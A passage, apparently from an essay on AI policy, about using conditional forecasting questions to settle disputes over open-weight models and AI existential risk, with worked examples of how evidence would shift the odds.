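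The Forecasting Research Institute had less success with a harder dispute, over whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It brought together people who disagreed and asked them to find questions that would change their minds. One group put the chance at about 20% and the other at about 0.12%, and neither moved much. They expected one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Disputes over open weights may be easier to settle, since many concern what models can do now, but the organisers of a joint trial should not expect it to change anyone's mind.

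Opponents who won't commit to a consequence can still answer conditional questions, such as "If an open-weight model takes over Zero Energy in at least half of its attempts by the end of 2027, will attackers using such a model cause over $1 billion of damage within the next year?" Suppose a supporter of open weights says 3% and a supporter of limits says 20%. If no model meets the condition, the question is void. If one does and no such damage follows, the odds shift by only 1.2 to one towards the supporter of open weights. If the damage does follow, they shift by nearly seven to one towards the supporter of limits. Ten independent questions of this kind, all resolved "no", would together shift the odds by nearly seven to one towards the supporter of open weights.
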